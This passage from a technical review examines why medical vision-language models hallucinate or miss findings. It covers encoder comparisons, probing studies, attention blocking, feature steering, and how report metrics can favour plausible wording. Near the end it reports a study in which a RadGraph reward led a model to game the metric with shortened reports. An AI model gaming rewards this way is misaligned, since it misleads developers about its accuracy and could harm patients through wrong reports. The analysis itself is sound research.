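| EGMA | 3,689 images with reports and eye-tracking | 0.229 | 0.486 | 0.796 |
| RAD-DINO | 838,336 images, no text | 0.198 | 0.547 | 0.973 |
| CheXWorld | About 500,000 images, no text | 0.206 | 0.540 | 0.969 |

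BiomedCLIP does better than RAD-DINO on RadGraph but worse on the other two measures. The two encoders that learned without text have the lowest RadGraph scores and the highest SembScores. Learning from text may help a model name specific findings and their locations, while learning from images alone may help it better capture the overall pattern of disease. This is only a possibility, because the comparison covers just five encoders, which also differ in size, design and data.

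The same table includes complete models such as MAIRA-2 and MedGemma, which used their own language models. MAIRA-2's RadGraph score of 0.193 is lower than BiomedCLIP's, but the difference could be due to its language model rather than its encoder.

The ranking also depends on the disease. When Liu and colleagues trained the encoders to outline abnormalities, RAD-DINO had a higher overlap score than BiomedCLIP on pneumonia (79.2% against 77.3%) and a lower one on pneumothorax (59.2% against 62.5%).

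In *MedVTok*, Ma, Ji and colleagues (2026) compared medical encoders whose features can also be used to reconstruct the image. They put each encoder into the LLaVA-Med design and trained only the connector and language model. Their own encoder, MedVTok, averaged 46.5% on six sets of medical questions, while MedITok, which had learned from millions of captions, averaged 45.4%. MedVTok was not trained directly on image–text pairs, but the result doesn't show that text is unnecessary, because MedVTok learned to imitate several existing medical encoders, some of which had been trained with text.

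An encoder can preserve an image's detail well without grouping images well by disease. On X-rays, an encoder called MedVAE reproduced the image more accurately than MedITok (37.0 against 34.7 decibels, where higher is better). But when Ma and colleagues classified children's chest X-rays by matching each one to the training images with the most similar features, MedVAE reached 73.4% accuracy and MedITok 95.0%. MedVAE's weaker grouping by disease may make its features harder for a language model to use.

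### Is CLIP to blame for misplaced attention?

Chang, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Enhancing Medical Large Vision-Language Models via Alignment Distillation*, suspect that general CLIP encoders are a primary cause of hallucination in medical models. They plotted LLaVA-Med-1.5's visual features for 100 abdominal CT scans in two dimensions. Features from liver tumours were mixed with those from healthy liver and nearby organs. UniMed-CLIP, an encoder trained on medical images and text, separated them better.

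Chang and colleagues also asked LLaVA-Med-1.5 whether one scan showed liver cancer. The model's attention was mostly outside the tumour, and it answered that there were no signs of cancer. They call this a hallucination, although a false denial can also count as an omission.

The maps are weak evidence against CLIP because they compare features from different parts of the models. UniMed-CLIP's features came from the encoder, while LLaVA-Med's came from layers inside its language model. CLIP might have separated the tumours well before the connector or the language model lost the distinction. The attention maps have the same problem.

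Chang and colleagues then trained two medical models to imitate UniMed-CLIP without replacing their encoders. The method, alignment distillation, adds two terms to the usual training error. One compares how similar the patches of an image are to one another:

L_vis = (1/N²) Σᵢ Σⱼ (Sᵢⱼ − Eᵢⱼ)²

Sᵢⱼ is the similarity between patches i and j inside the language model, Eᵢⱼ is their similarity according to UniMed-CLIP, and N is the number of patches. If UniMed-CLIP gives two patches of liver similar features, the language model should too. The other term moves the language model's attention towards the regions that UniMed-CLIP attends to.

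The gains were small. The table compares the method with ordinary fine-tuning, using the same procedure for choosing words.

| Model | Test reports | Clinical score, ordinary fine-tuning | Clinical score, with distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuatuoGPT-Vision | IU X-ray | 55.8 | 56.3 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision | MIMIC-CXR | 27.6 | 29.5 |
| LLaVA-Med-1.5 | IU X-ray | 53.7 | 55.6 |
| LLaVA-Med-1.5 | MIMIC-CXR | 25.0 | 25.7 |

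The finished models still received their original encoders' features, so these improvements had to come from using those features better. This suggests at least part of the problem was in the language model, so the improvements don't confirm that CLIP was the cause.

Feeding UniMed-CLIP's features directly into the model made results worse. Chang and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch, because the rest of the model had been trained on different features. A better encoder may therefore help only after the connector and language model are retrained, which the study did not test.

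### Changing only the training objective

Most of these comparisons involve encoders that different teams built from different data. In *Does Vision-Language Pretraining Granularity Matter?* (September 2026), Musinguzi, Katumba and Mitra instead trained the same network from scratch on the same 100,000 chest X-ray studies at 384 pixels, once with each of nine training objectives. They then froze each encoder and trained identical report-writing networks on a separate set of studies from the same collection.

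The table shows the five single objectives. "Whole image" objectives use the complete report, while "region" objectives pair phrases with marked parts of the chest. Detection is the average precision for locating abnormalities, out of 100.

| Objective | Detection | RadGraph, MIMIC-CXR | RadGraph, IU X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image, contrastive | 2.7 | 15.4 | 30.3 |
| Whole image, yes-or-no matching | 5.0 | 15.2 | 31.9 |
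| Whole image, writing the report | 3.8 | 16.2 | 32.8 |
| Region, contrastive | 6.6 | 16.2 | 30.7 |
| Region, writing phrases | 5.6 | 16.3 | 29.9 |

Ordinary contrastive training was the worst at locating abnormalities. This is consistent with its loss, which rewards matching an image with its report but not locating each abnormality. The version that classifies each image–text pair separately as matching or not, which SigLIP also uses, did almost twice as well. Training that matches image regions with phrases did best.

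The report scores varied much less. The encoder with the best detection score located abnormalities more than twice as well as the worst, yet its reports scored less than one point higher on either collection. Either the report writers made little use of the extra location information, or using it barely raised their RadGraph scores.

This is the cleanest test of training objectives among these studies, but all nine encoders were weak. A simple classifier using features from the best single-objective encoder reached an AUC of only 65.3% for 14 findings, and even the highest detection score was low. Larger training sets could change the ranking. Every encoder learned from radiographs with text, so the results can't show whether radiographs work better than photographs, or whether training with text works better than training on images alone.

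Liu and colleagues compared CheXLoc with their earlier model, PriorRG, which uses the same encoders, report writer, data and training schedule. Both models match whole images with whole reports, but CheXLoc also matches image patches with clinically important words such as "opacity", "effusion" and "no". The added matching raised clinical F1 over 14 findings from 0.511 to 0.534 and 1/RadCliQ-V1 from 1.050 to 1.301.

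The extra objective did not always help. When Liu and colleagues weighted all the clinical words equally in training, 1/RadCliQ-V1 still rose to 1.242, but clinical F1 fell to 0.425. On the first measure alone, this version would have looked clearly better than PriorRG.

### From better scores to fewer invented findings

Most of these scores, like clinical F1, mix missed and invented findings. ClinFusion's published averages also mix the two, although they come from a language model that sorts findings into matched, missed and hallucinated.

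The comparison between PriorRG and CheXLoc comes closest to testing whether changing an encoder's training makes a model's findings depend on the lesion. Liu and colleagues made two copies of radiographs with marked abnormalities, keeping only the marked area in one and blacking it out in the other. A model scores well if it reports the finding and little else from the first copy, and omits that finding but still reports the other correct ones from the second.

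| Finding | PriorRG | CheXLoc |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 0.243 | 0.377 |
| Pulmonary oedema | 0.287 | 0.387 |
| Pleural effusion | 0.251 | 0.292 |
| Lung opacity | 0.299 | 0.316 |

CheXLoc improved on all four findings, most clearly on pneumothorax and oedema. The gains were smaller for effusion and opacity, two of the findings that models most often falsely reported in Wang and Li's tests. These scores also fall when a model misses findings, so they are not hallucination rates. A black patch is also an unnatural input, and a large one can hide more than the target.

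In one example, CheXLoc and MAIRA-2 both correctly reported a left-sided pneumothorax when given only the marked area. When Liu and colleagues blacked out that area, CheXLoc stopped reporting the pneumothorax, but MAIRA-2 still did. MAIRA-2's encoder had evidently captured the abnormality well enough for the model to report it when it was visible, so poor vision alone doesn't explain the false report.

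## Is the evidence missing from the encoder or ignored by the language model?

If a model writes "no pneumothorax" for a chest X-ray that shows one, the error alone is not enough to tell whether the encoder or the language model caused it. The encoder may have lost the thin line at the edge of the lung, or the language model may have ignored it even though the encoder's features still contain it.

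Researchers try to determine whether the evidence is missing from the encoder or ignored by the language model by training probes on the model's internal features. If a probe can detect a pneumothorax from the encoder's features but the model's answer is wrong, the fault lies after the encoder. If the probe also fails, the fault may be in the encoder.

*Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* (2026) turns this reasoning into two numbers. The task is to count black stones on a 19 × 19 grid, and a probe on the encoder's features decides for each grid position whether it holds a stone:

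- vision gap = |probe's count − true count|
- language gap = |probe's count − model's answer|

Suppose there are 60 stones, the probe counts 58 and the model answers 40. The vision gap is 2 and the language gap is 18, so most of the error arose after the encoder.

*Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025) found a similar pattern in charts. Probes recovered the positions of objects from the encoders of three models with 100% accuracy, but were less accurate on the language models' layers.

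### What probes cannot show

Even when a probe succeeds, the language model may be unable to use the same information, because it was trained differently from the probe and may not have learned to respond to that pattern in the features.

The probe may also have learned something other than the finding. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes probes for pneumothorax, which doctors often treat with a chest drain. When the researchers left out the positive films with a drain, the AUC fell for every model, including from 0.786 to 0.598 for Lingshu. Part of the original score therefore came from detecting the drain. The drain-free set had only 92 images, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

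Using the test data to choose the best layer also inflates the result. In the same study, the best layer of a Qwen model had an AUC of 0.634, which fell to 0.578 when the researchers chose the layer without the test data.

Some probes don't transfer to new patients. In *Modalens*, Cajas Ordóñez, Lange and colleagues (2026) fixed their analysis in advance and ran a probe of MedGemma-27B once on 650 patients they had not used elsewhere. The probe's AUC fell from 0.792 to 0.458, which is no better than chance.

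A failed probe does not prove that the information is absent. In one example from *MedProb* (2026), the model correctly identified lung tissue in an image, but a probe on its internal features got the same question wrong. The probe was linear, so it could only add up weighted features, and the model may have encoded the tissue in a more complicated way.

Information theory gives a way to detect such misses. If the language model processes the image before it reaches the question, its image features depend only on what the encoder supplied, so

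I(finding; later image features) ≤ I(finding; encoder features)

Here, I is the amount of information the features contain about the finding. Later layers can make this information easier to extract, but they cannot add to it. If a probe does better on a later layer than on the encoder, the encoder probe must have failed to extract some of the information in the encoder's features.

### Fourteen medical models, layer by layer

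The most detailed probing study of medical models is *Lost in the Hype* (April 2026). Zhu and colleagues tested 14 open models from six families, including MedGemma, Lingshu and HuatuoGPT-Vision, on three classification tasks. They fine-tuned each model on each task and trained probes on every layer before and after fine-tuning.

| Test | Images | Choice | Average accuracy after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
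| Breast ultrasound | 780 | Normal, benign or malignant | 86.2% |
| Chest CT | 746 | COVID-19 or not | 81.4% |
| Children's chest radiographs | 5,856 | Normal or pneumonia | 75.8% |

The models generally did worse than conventional image classifiers, which are much smaller. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to four failure modes:

- The encoder's features do not separate the conditions well enough.
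- The connector blurs fine detail on the way to the language model.
- The language model does little to refine the visual tokens, partly because they come before the question.
- The written answer does not match what the final internal features contain.

The evidence that visual information is lost is weakest for the connector, because the probes were almost as accurate after it as before it. Results varied more across the language models. In some, probe accuracy dropped sharply at the first layer and then recovered, while in others it stayed flat or slowly declined. The written answers rarely matched the accuracy of the last probe, though they sometimes exceeded it.

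The study's summary score can give a misleading impression of loss. Zhu and colleagues define the "feature health" of each component as

health = P_end × (1 + G) × V

P_end is the probe's accuracy at the component's last layer. G raises the health score for improvement over the component's first and worst layers, and V lowers it for fluctuation between layers. If accuracy rises steadily from 60% to 80% through an encoder and the connector keeps it at 80%, the encoder's health is about 98 and the connector's is 80, although the connector lost nothing. The fall in average health on the ultrasound test, from 104.8 for the encoders to 85.0 for the connectors, therefore doesn't measure lost information.

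### Can the encoder learn the task?

In a separate experiment, Zhu and colleagues detached the encoders from two models and trained the encoders directly as classifiers. The table compares this approach with ordinary fine-tuning of the whole model and with a probe on the encoder's last layer.

| Model and test | Whole model, fine-tuned | Probe on the encoder | Encoder trained as a classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
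| MedGemma 1.5, chest radiographs | 70.0% | 69.9% | 85.2% |
| MedGemma 1.5, breast ultrasound | 89.3% | 86.0% | 93.3% |
| MedGemma 1.5, chest CT | 83.7% | 81.3% | 89.1% |
| ShizhenGPT-7B, chest radiographs | 73.7% | 74.5% | 88.3% |
| ShizhenGPT-7B, breast ultrasound | 86.0% | 84.7% | 89.3% |
| ShizhenGPT-7B, chest CT | 81.3% | 79.8% | 81.3% |

For MedGemma 1.5 on chest radiographs, the whole model did no better than the probe, which suggests that the encoder's features are the limit. The same encoder reached 85.2% after direct training, so the images must contain enough evidence and the network can extract it. But direct training changes the features, so the original ones may not have captured that evidence.

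Zhu and colleagues blame the training objective. They think training a model to write text gives its encoder features that are less useful for telling conditions apart. This is plausible for the original training, where many words in a long answer have nothing to do with the diagnosis. It explains the fine-tuning less well, because the target there was a single diagnosis, and the loss for that target, −log p("pneumonia"), is almost the same as a classifier's. The advantage of direct training may instead come from a shorter route to the encoder or from larger changes to its weights. When fine-tuning of the earlier MedGemma-4B also updated the encoder, accuracy on the radiographs rose from 70.5% to 74.8%, but it fell slightly on the other two tests.

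Accuracy also doesn't show whether a model missed findings or hallucinated them. Zhu and colleagues report an F1 of 80.9% for the fine-tuned MedGemma-4B, alongside the 70.5% accuracy. The collection's standard test set has 390 pneumonia films and 234 normal ones, and both figures would fit if the model found every case of pneumonia but also reported it on 184 normal films. By that calculation, the model hallucinated pneumonia on 79% of the normal films.

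With too low a threshold for reporting pneumonia, the model could give this result even if its features separated the films fairly well. About 74% of the films outside the test set show pneumonia, so training on them would bias the model towards reporting it. A probe trained on the same films could have the same bias, so its 69.9% accuracy is weaker evidence of missing information than it appears. The AUC would be a better guide because it doesn't depend on a threshold.

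### The small effect of medical adaptation

Zhu and colleagues also measured how much medical training had helped the models. They fine-tuned the general models that five of the medical models were built on, and compared average accuracy over the three tests.

| Medical model | General model | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | +1.37 |
| Lingshu-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | +1.27 |
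| ShizhenGPT-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | +0.59 |
| MedGemma 1.5 | Gemma 3 4B | +1.17 |
| MedGemma-4B | Gemma 3 4B | −1.66 |

These differences are small given the millions of medical examples that some of the models trained on. But every model had also trained on images like those in the test, which would narrow any lead from earlier medical training. The comparison doesn't show how the models would differ without that training on similar images, or when they write reports. ShizhenGPT is mainly a model for traditional Chinese medicine, so a large gain on CT would have been surprising.

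### Information that the answers miss

Studies of general images attribute more of the problem to the language model. Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, blurred the part of a picture that a question was about and measured how much the next-word probabilities changed. Across six models and three benchmarks, the blur barely changed them for 40% to 97% of the questions.

Zhang then took 83 questions on which Qwen3-VL had shown almost no response and trained a probe on each model's encoder to tell blurred pictures from clear ones. The probes were right 72% to 79% of the time, but the models' most likely first word changed in only 2% to 11% of cases. Zhang concludes that the encoders register the change but the language models do not pass it on.

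However, the probes detected whether an image was blurred, not what the right answer was. If a blurred spoon is still recognisable, the answer "yes" should not change. Zhang's gap of 66 to 71 percentage points is the probe's accuracy minus the share of answers that changed, but a probe that guessed at random would still produce a gap of 39 to 48 points. Many unresponsive answers were also correct. On POPE, which asks whether an object is in a picture, Qwen3-VL was wrong on only 10.5% of the fifth of questions where it was least responsive.

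In *Grid2Matrix*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by giving the probe and the model the same task. They showed models a grid of coloured squares and asked for the matching grid of numbers. With three colours, guessing gets about 33% of the squares right. Qwen3-VL-8B got 35.0% right on a 12 × 12 grid, while a probe on its encoder got 100% right on a 32 × 32 grid. The researchers call this gap "digital agnosia", after a condition in which people can see an object but not recognise it.

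The gap is too large to dismiss, though the comparison favours the probe, which was trained on such grids when the full model was not. The model also had to output 144 numbers in order while keeping track of its position, and its accuracy tended to fall towards the right and the bottom of the grid. The 32 × 32 grid also puts exactly one square in each of the encoder's patches. With the smaller squares of a 48 × 48 grid, the probe's accuracy fell to 72.3%, so these encoders also lose fine detail.

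Better features did not always produce better answers. A larger encoder in the InternVL3.5 family raised the probe's accuracy on 48 × 48 grids from 98.75% to 100%. But the full model with that encoder got 39.6% of the squares right on 12 × 12 grids, compared with 46.2% for a smaller model.

In *Lost in Embeddings*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) identified each picture's nearest neighbours, the pictures with the most similar features, before and after the connector. About half of these neighbours changed in LLaVA and Idefics2. Almost 90% changed in Qwen2.5-VL, yet its features became better for finding pictures of the same bird species. A change of neighbours therefore shows that the connector rearranged the features, but not that it lost information.

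Li and colleagues also trained networks to reconstruct the encoder's features from the connector's output. For LLaVA and Idefics2, answers were less accurate when the reconstruction was poor in the part of the image relevant to the question. There was no clear link for Qwen2.5-VL. They acknowledge that their own networks could have caused the poor reconstructions.

Inside the language model, each visual token has a "key", which determines how strongly other tokens attend to it, and a "value", which is the content they receive. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (Liu, Kamath and colleagues, 2025) tested whether visual tasks could be solved using the values alone. In LLaVA-OneVision, performance at outlining objects from the values improved over roughly the first half of the layers and then fell steeply.

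On 234 questions about which of two pictures matched the style of a third, the model was right 53.8% of the time, while a simple comparison of the values was right about 81% of the time. On 33.3% of the questions, the comparison was right and the model was wrong. That figure overstates how much usable information the model missed, because a coin flip would have been right where the model was wrong on about 23% of the questions.

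In the language model's last ten layers, Liu and colleagues also blocked the text from attending to keys that were almost identical for every picture. The model's score on POPE rose from 78.1 to 81.2. The encoder's output was the same, so at least some of the errors came from how the language model used its visual tokens.

### Does this carry over to medical images?

Coloured squares and painting styles are much easier to detect than a small pneumothorax, so a language model that fails to use clear evidence in photographs may receive much weaker evidence from a radiograph. Zhu and colleagues found that the encoder probes did worst on chest radiographs and that the language models seldom compensated for this.

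Some medical evidence also points to a fault after the encoder. In the experiments by Maye-Lasserre and colleagues, two report generators left out most of the findings that a classifier had correctly detected from the same encoder's features. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* used probes on the last layer of the language model, just before the answer. Some models kept answering "no" to questions about pneumothorax even though these probes detected the finding more often than chance. The signal was weaker in these models than in those that answered correctly.

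A language model can take weak evidence of a finding into account and still answer "no", because by Bayes' rule "no" can remain the more likely answer when the finding is rare. A probe trained on equal numbers of positive and negative films does not learn that the finding is rare, so it could answer "yes" from the same features. A single error can have causes in both components if the encoder supplies a weak signal and the language model gives it too little weight against the prior.

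### When the prompt already contains a report

Text in the prompt can make a model much less responsive to the image. Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues tested this with MedGemma-27B on 3,199 radiographs from 293 patients. They asked 14 yes-or-no questions about each radiograph, then repeated the questions with a radiograph from another study, usually of the same patient. When the prompt included the radiologist's report, they kept that report unchanged.

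With the report in the prompt, 4.26% of the answers changed after the swap, compared with 20.94% without it. The effect also appeared in models from two other families. It persisted when the prompt warned that the report might be wrong or might not describe the image.

Following the report may be reasonable, since it records an expert's reading. The model's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on "yes" and "no" cases) was 77.0% with the report alone, 66.5% with the image alone and 71.7% with both. This comparison favours the report because the correct answers also came from reports. But the model also followed reports that the researchers had altered to state the opposite of the original finding.

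The 20.94% does not measure how well the model reads images, because most swaps did not change the report-based label for the finding in question, so many answers should have stayed the same. Without the report, the model also answered "yes" to almost every question about some findings, whatever the image showed. A version of the test with a slightly different prompt and no report gave better evidence that the swaps mattered. Answers changed in 37.4% of cases where an image classifier detected a change in the finding and in 12.1% where it did not.

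Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues tested where in the 62-layer language model the report influences the answer. They blocked the later text from attending to the report, starting at different layers, in 400 cases with one question each.

| Condition | Answers that changed after the swap |
|---|---|
| Report available throughout | 1.50% |
| Blocked from layer 0 onwards | 7.75% |
| Blocked from layer 20 onwards | 12.25% |
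| Blocked from layer 22 onwards | 14.00% |
| Blocked from layer 28 onwards | 2.00% |
| No report in the prompt | 12.00% |

Blocking had no effect from layer 32 onwards, perhaps because the model had already copied what it needed from the report into its features for other words. Blocking any single layer also had little effect, which suggests that the information can take several routes.

This is stronger evidence than a probe, because the researchers changed the model's access to the text while keeping the images and encoder the same. The size of the effect is harder to interpret, because a block starting at layer 0 covers every layer that a block starting at layer 20 covers, yet it changed fewer answers. Some of the changes may therefore come from disrupting the model rather than from hiding the report. Blocking the question instead of the report also changed answers around layers 22 to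 27, so the researchers limit their conclusion about the report to blocks that start between layers 0 and 20.

Removing the report made MedGemma respond to the image but did not make it interpret the image correctly. In the version with one question per case, its balanced accuracy without the report was 47.9%, about the same as guessing.

### Changing MAIRA-2's internal features

Researchers can also try to find the internal features that represent a finding and adjust them directly. Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, did this with MAIRA-2. A sparse autoencoder is a network that re-expresses a model's internal state as a combination of a few features from a large set, in the hope that each feature stands for one concept:

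x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Here x is the internal state for one token, b is a constant, dᵢ is the direction of feature i, and fᵢ is how strongly that feature is active. Most of the fᵢ are zero. Bouzid and colleagues used 16,384 features for a layer in the middle of MAIRA-2's language model, with an average of 256 active at a time.

GPT-4o described each feature from examples of text that activated it. The researchers tested how well each description predicted whether the feature was active on new examples. Only 288 features (1.8%) had an F1 above 0.75, and 46% scored below the 0.5 expected from guessing. The clear features included pleural effusion, chest tubes and the use of "however". Because GPT-4o received no images, these descriptions can't show whether the effusion feature represents fluid in the image or the mention of fluid in the text.

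To steer the model, the researchers added a multiple of one feature's direction to the internal state of every token:

steered x = x + αdᵢ

They set α to 10 to strengthen a concept and to −10 to weaken it, then had a language model compare the reports before and after. Across the features they tested, about 35% of reports did not change. Unintended changes were more common than intended ones, and even the best feature changed its target and nothing else in only 11.3% of reports.

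In one successful case, a feature for describing findings without comparison removed every reference to an earlier film. "Compared with the prior study, lung volumes are lower" became "Lung volumes are low", and the other findings stayed the same. This corrected, inside the model, the same fault that Quigley and colleagues had reduced by editing the training text.

Other attempts created hallucinated findings. Strengthening the effusion feature changed a report that had ruled out an effusion into one that described a small left effusion. Strengthening a feature for phoning urgent results added a pneumothorax and a left effusion, perhaps because radiologists often phone about serious findings.

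Steering changed neither the radiographs nor the encoder's output, so a change inside the language model is enough to produce a false report of an effusion. This does not show whether MAIRA-2's ordinary false reports of effusions arise in the same way. The steering also altered the internal states of the visual tokens, so it may have changed the language model's representation of the image as well as its choice of words.

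## Do report metrics and training rewards favour plausible wording?

The usual metrics compare a generated report with the reference report and never use the image. A report can therefore score well because it is worded like a typical reference, even if it is wrong about the patient. Developers use these scores to choose between models, and some also use them as training rewards.

### How the common metrics work

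| Metric | What it measures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | Share of the generated report's short word sequences that also occur in the reference | A change to one important word |
| ROUGE-L | Longest series of words that both reports contain in the same order, with gaps allowed | A change to one important word |
| CheXbert F1 | Agreement on up to 14 conditions, which software labels in each report | Other conditions, location and severity |
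| RadGraph F1 | Agreement on the findings, anatomy and relations that software extracts | Two phrases with the same meaning |
| RadCliQ | A weighted combination of BLEU, RadGraph F1 and two measures of similarity | Much of what its parts miss |
| GREEN | Matched findings / (matched findings + significant errors), as counted by a language model | Errors the language model overlooks |

A simple version of ROUGE-L shows how word overlap can mislead. If the longest shared series has L words and the two reports have m and n words,

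ROUGE-L = 2L / (m + n)

Suppose a radiologist writes: "The heart is moderately enlarged. The lungs are clear. There is no pleural effusion or pneumothorax. No acute bony abnormality." The table shows how three invented reports score against this reference. The last column is the F1 for positive findings, assuming the labelling software makes no mistakes.

| Generated report | ROUGE-L | Label F1 |
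|---|---|---|
| "The heart is normal in size. The lungs are clear. There is no pleural effusion or pneumothorax. No acute bony abnormality." | 0.88 | 0 |
| "Moderate cardiomegaly. Both lungs look normal. Pleural spaces are free of fluid and air. Bones intact." | 0.11 | 1 |
| "The heart is moderately enlarged. The lungs are clear. There is a pleural effusion and a pneumothorax. No acute bony abnormality." | 0.88 | 0.5 |

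The stock normal report misses the only abnormality but shares 18 words with the reference in the same order, while the second report is correct but shares only two. The third report has two hallucinated findings but scores as high as the first because they changed only a few words.

Pino, Parra and colleagues (2020), in *Inspecting state of the art performance and NLP metrics*, wrote one normal report from common sentences and used it for every patient in the IU X-ray collection. This report scored 0.357 on ROUGE-L, and four published systems scored between 0.311 and 0.380. About 76% of the sentences in the collection described no abnormality, so the fixed report often matched them.

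Label scores showed that the fixed report and the reports from some trained networks gave little information about the patients. The fixed report had an AUC of 0.500 over 14 conditions, which is chance, and the two networks that Pino and colleagues trained themselves reached only 0.505 and 0.508. Two of the published systems scored well above the fixed report on one overlap metric, CIDEr-D (1.335 and 1.490 against 0.293), but they identified the conditions about as accurately as the fixed report did.

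### Do scores fall when a report invents findings?

Schwartz and colleagues tested metrics on ReXVal, a set of 200 candidate reports for 50 chest radiographs in which six radiologists had counted the errors. For each pair of reports on the same radiograph, they checked whether the report with fewer false findings scored higher on the metric. They also had two other radiologists mark errors in 100 reports by MAIRA-2 and LLaVA-Rad, and compared reports on different radiographs. Guessing would pick the report with fewer false findings 50% of the time.

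| Metric | ReXVal | Generated reports, reader 1 | Generated reports, reader 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | 42.2% | 47.4% | 62.7% |
| ROUGE-L | 46.1% | 44.6% | 65.7% |
| CheXbert F1 | 56.2% | 48.5% | 60.8% |
| RadGraph F1 | 67.2% | 42.9% | 57.7% |
| GREEN | 71.4% | 51.6% | 58.7% |
| CRIMSON | 77.7% | 75.8% | 76.0% |

On ReXVal, BLEU and ROUGE-L were no better than chance at identifying which report had more false findings. GREEN did much better on ReXVal, but was not clearly better than chance on model-written reports. Only CRIMSON, a newer metric that also uses a language model as judge, did well in all three columns.

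ReXVal is a harsh test for BLEU because of how its designers chose the candidate reports. For each radiograph, they selected the best-matching reports from other patients according to BLEU, BERTScore, CheXbert and RadGraph F1. The report selected using BLEU should therefore have the highest BLEU score in its group, so the test largely measures whether the radiologists also rated that report best. The generated reports avoid this problem, but the two readers often disagreed about false findings. Depending on which reader served as the standard, the other reader's counts ordered the reports correctly in 71.0% or 57.5% of cases.

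A report with no findings at all scored higher than MAIRA-2's report on 1.0% to 90.7% of radiographs, depending on the metric. So with some metrics, a model could usually improve its score by leaving out all findings.

### Rewording the reference changes the winner

Radiologists who agree about an image may still write very different reports. Jeong, Li and colleagues measured how much this affects the scores of nine chest X-ray models on four collections in *Reporting Practice Matters* (September 2026). They had a language model rewrite the reference reports in up to 12 ways, for example by shortening the normal findings or merging "heart" and "mediastinum" into "cardiomediastinal". Radiologists compared 480 rewritten reports with the originals and found a major clinical discrepancy in only six.

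Rewording the reference reports changed how models ranked on MIMIC-CXR, even though the models' own reports stayed the same. With the original references, the model Libra had the best RadCliQ score and another model, CheXOne, was third. When the references gave less space to normal findings, CheXOne came first and Libra second. Across all 12 kinds of rewording, CheXOne was significantly ahead of Libra in six, Libra was ahead in two, and four were ties.

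Some models scored better because their usual vocabulary matched the new references. MedVersa used "cardiomediastinal" in 59.6% of its reports on one collection, while MedGemma used it in 0.7%. Merging the anatomical terms in the references improved MedVersa's RadCliQ score by 0.07 and worsened MedGemma's by 0.13.

GREEN also gives credit for reporting normal findings. In one example, the reference described a granuloma (a small, usually harmless nodule) in the left lung. CheXagent missed it but correctly described the space around the lungs as normal, and its report scored 0.833, which is the score that five matched findings and one error would give. After Jeong and colleagues condensed the normal findings in the reference, GREEN counted no matches and the same report scored zero. CRIMSON, which is designed to ignore normal findings, was the most stable of the main clinical metrics in the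 study.

These results show that a score depends partly on writing style, but not that models with a better style score invent more findings. Style itself can also matter to a hospital, and Jeong and colleagues recommend testing against references that follow local conventions.

### Why a brief finding counts for little in next-word training

The same imbalance between stock wording and important findings affects training. Guo, Tahir and Wang (2026), in *REVA-PO*, give the usual training error for a report of T words as

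L = −(1/T) × [log p(w₁) + log p(w₂) + … + log p(w_T)]

where each probability depends on the image, the prompt and the earlier words. Every word has the same weight, so "no" before "pneumothorax" counts as much as "the" before "lungs".

Suppose that every report has 60 words, that one word determines whether it reports a pneumothorax, and that 2% of reports do. A model that learns nothing about pneumothorax from the image does best by giving it a probability of 2%. Its average error on that word, using natural logarithms, is

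−0.02 log 0.02 − 0.98 log 0.98 ≈ 0.098

Perfect detection of pneumothorax would remove this error, but averaged over 60 words, the reduction is only 0.0016 per word. The model could achieve the same reduction by getting slightly better at predicting stock phrases, raising the probability of each of the other 59 words from 95.0% to about 95.2%.

The model doesn't have to choose between the two, and training penalises a missed pneumothorax heavily. At a predicted probability of 2%, the error on that word is 3.9, far more than on any stock word. Because rare findings have a low average weight, a model can reach a good training score without learning to recognise them, but the low weight doesn't prevent it from learning them.

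*ReportQA* (2026) scores reports by having a language model answer clinical questions from them. It found that models that write reports were strongly biased towards negative statements, and that they did better when they answered the questions directly. This fits the calculation, although a bias towards negatives would cause omissions and false denials more often than invented disease.

### Training models on the metric itself

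Reinforcement learning can give a whole report a score instead of scoring each word separately. In the method used by most of the studies below, the model writes several reports for the same image, and software gives each a reward. Training then makes a report more or less likely according to its advantage:

advantage = (its reward − group average) / group standard deviation

*Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning*, from December 2025, compares four rewards on RadVLM, a chest X-ray model. BERTScore measures similarity in meaning between words, and GLEU is a relative of BLEU. Lower RadCliQ scores are better.

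| Reward | Average length (characters) | CheXbert F1 | RadGraph F1 | GREEN | RadCliQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 207 | 49.0 | 19.0 | 29.1 | 1.14 |
| RadCliQ | 171 | 57.0 | 25.8 | 32.7 | 0.86 |
| BERTScore | 206 | 56.5 | 23.9 | 33.1 | 0.93 |
| GLEU | 209 | 56.0 | 25.3 | 33.7 | 0.92 |
| RadGraph F1 | 93 | 34.1 | 20.1 | 23.5 | 1.20 |

The RadGraph F1 reward cut the reports to less than half their length and worsened every score except RadGraph F1. The researchers call this reward hacking, meaning the model raised its reward without doing the task better. The other three rewards improved all seven quality metrics in the study, including GREEN, which none of them used. Rewards based on wording do not necessarily make a model less accurate.

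Gains on the rewarded metric can still be misleading. The researchers also used the RadCliQ reward to train Qwen3-VL, a general-purpose model not previously trained on their radiology data. Its RadCliQ score, where lower is better, improved from 1.67 to 1.05, well ahead of MAIRA-2 at 1.42 and LLaVA-Rad at 1.34. But when all 14 conditions counted equally, its CheXbert F1 was only 22.3, compared with 35.8 for MAIRA-2 and 39.2 for LLaVA-Rad. Training raised its F1 by 12.1 points when common conditions counted for more, but by only 1.9 points when all counted equally. Qwen3-VL therefore seems to have learned mostly about common conditions and the expected wording.

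None of these scores counts hallucinated findings separately, so the study doesn't show whether the better-scoring models invented fewer of them.

### How a reward can pay for wrong or empty statements

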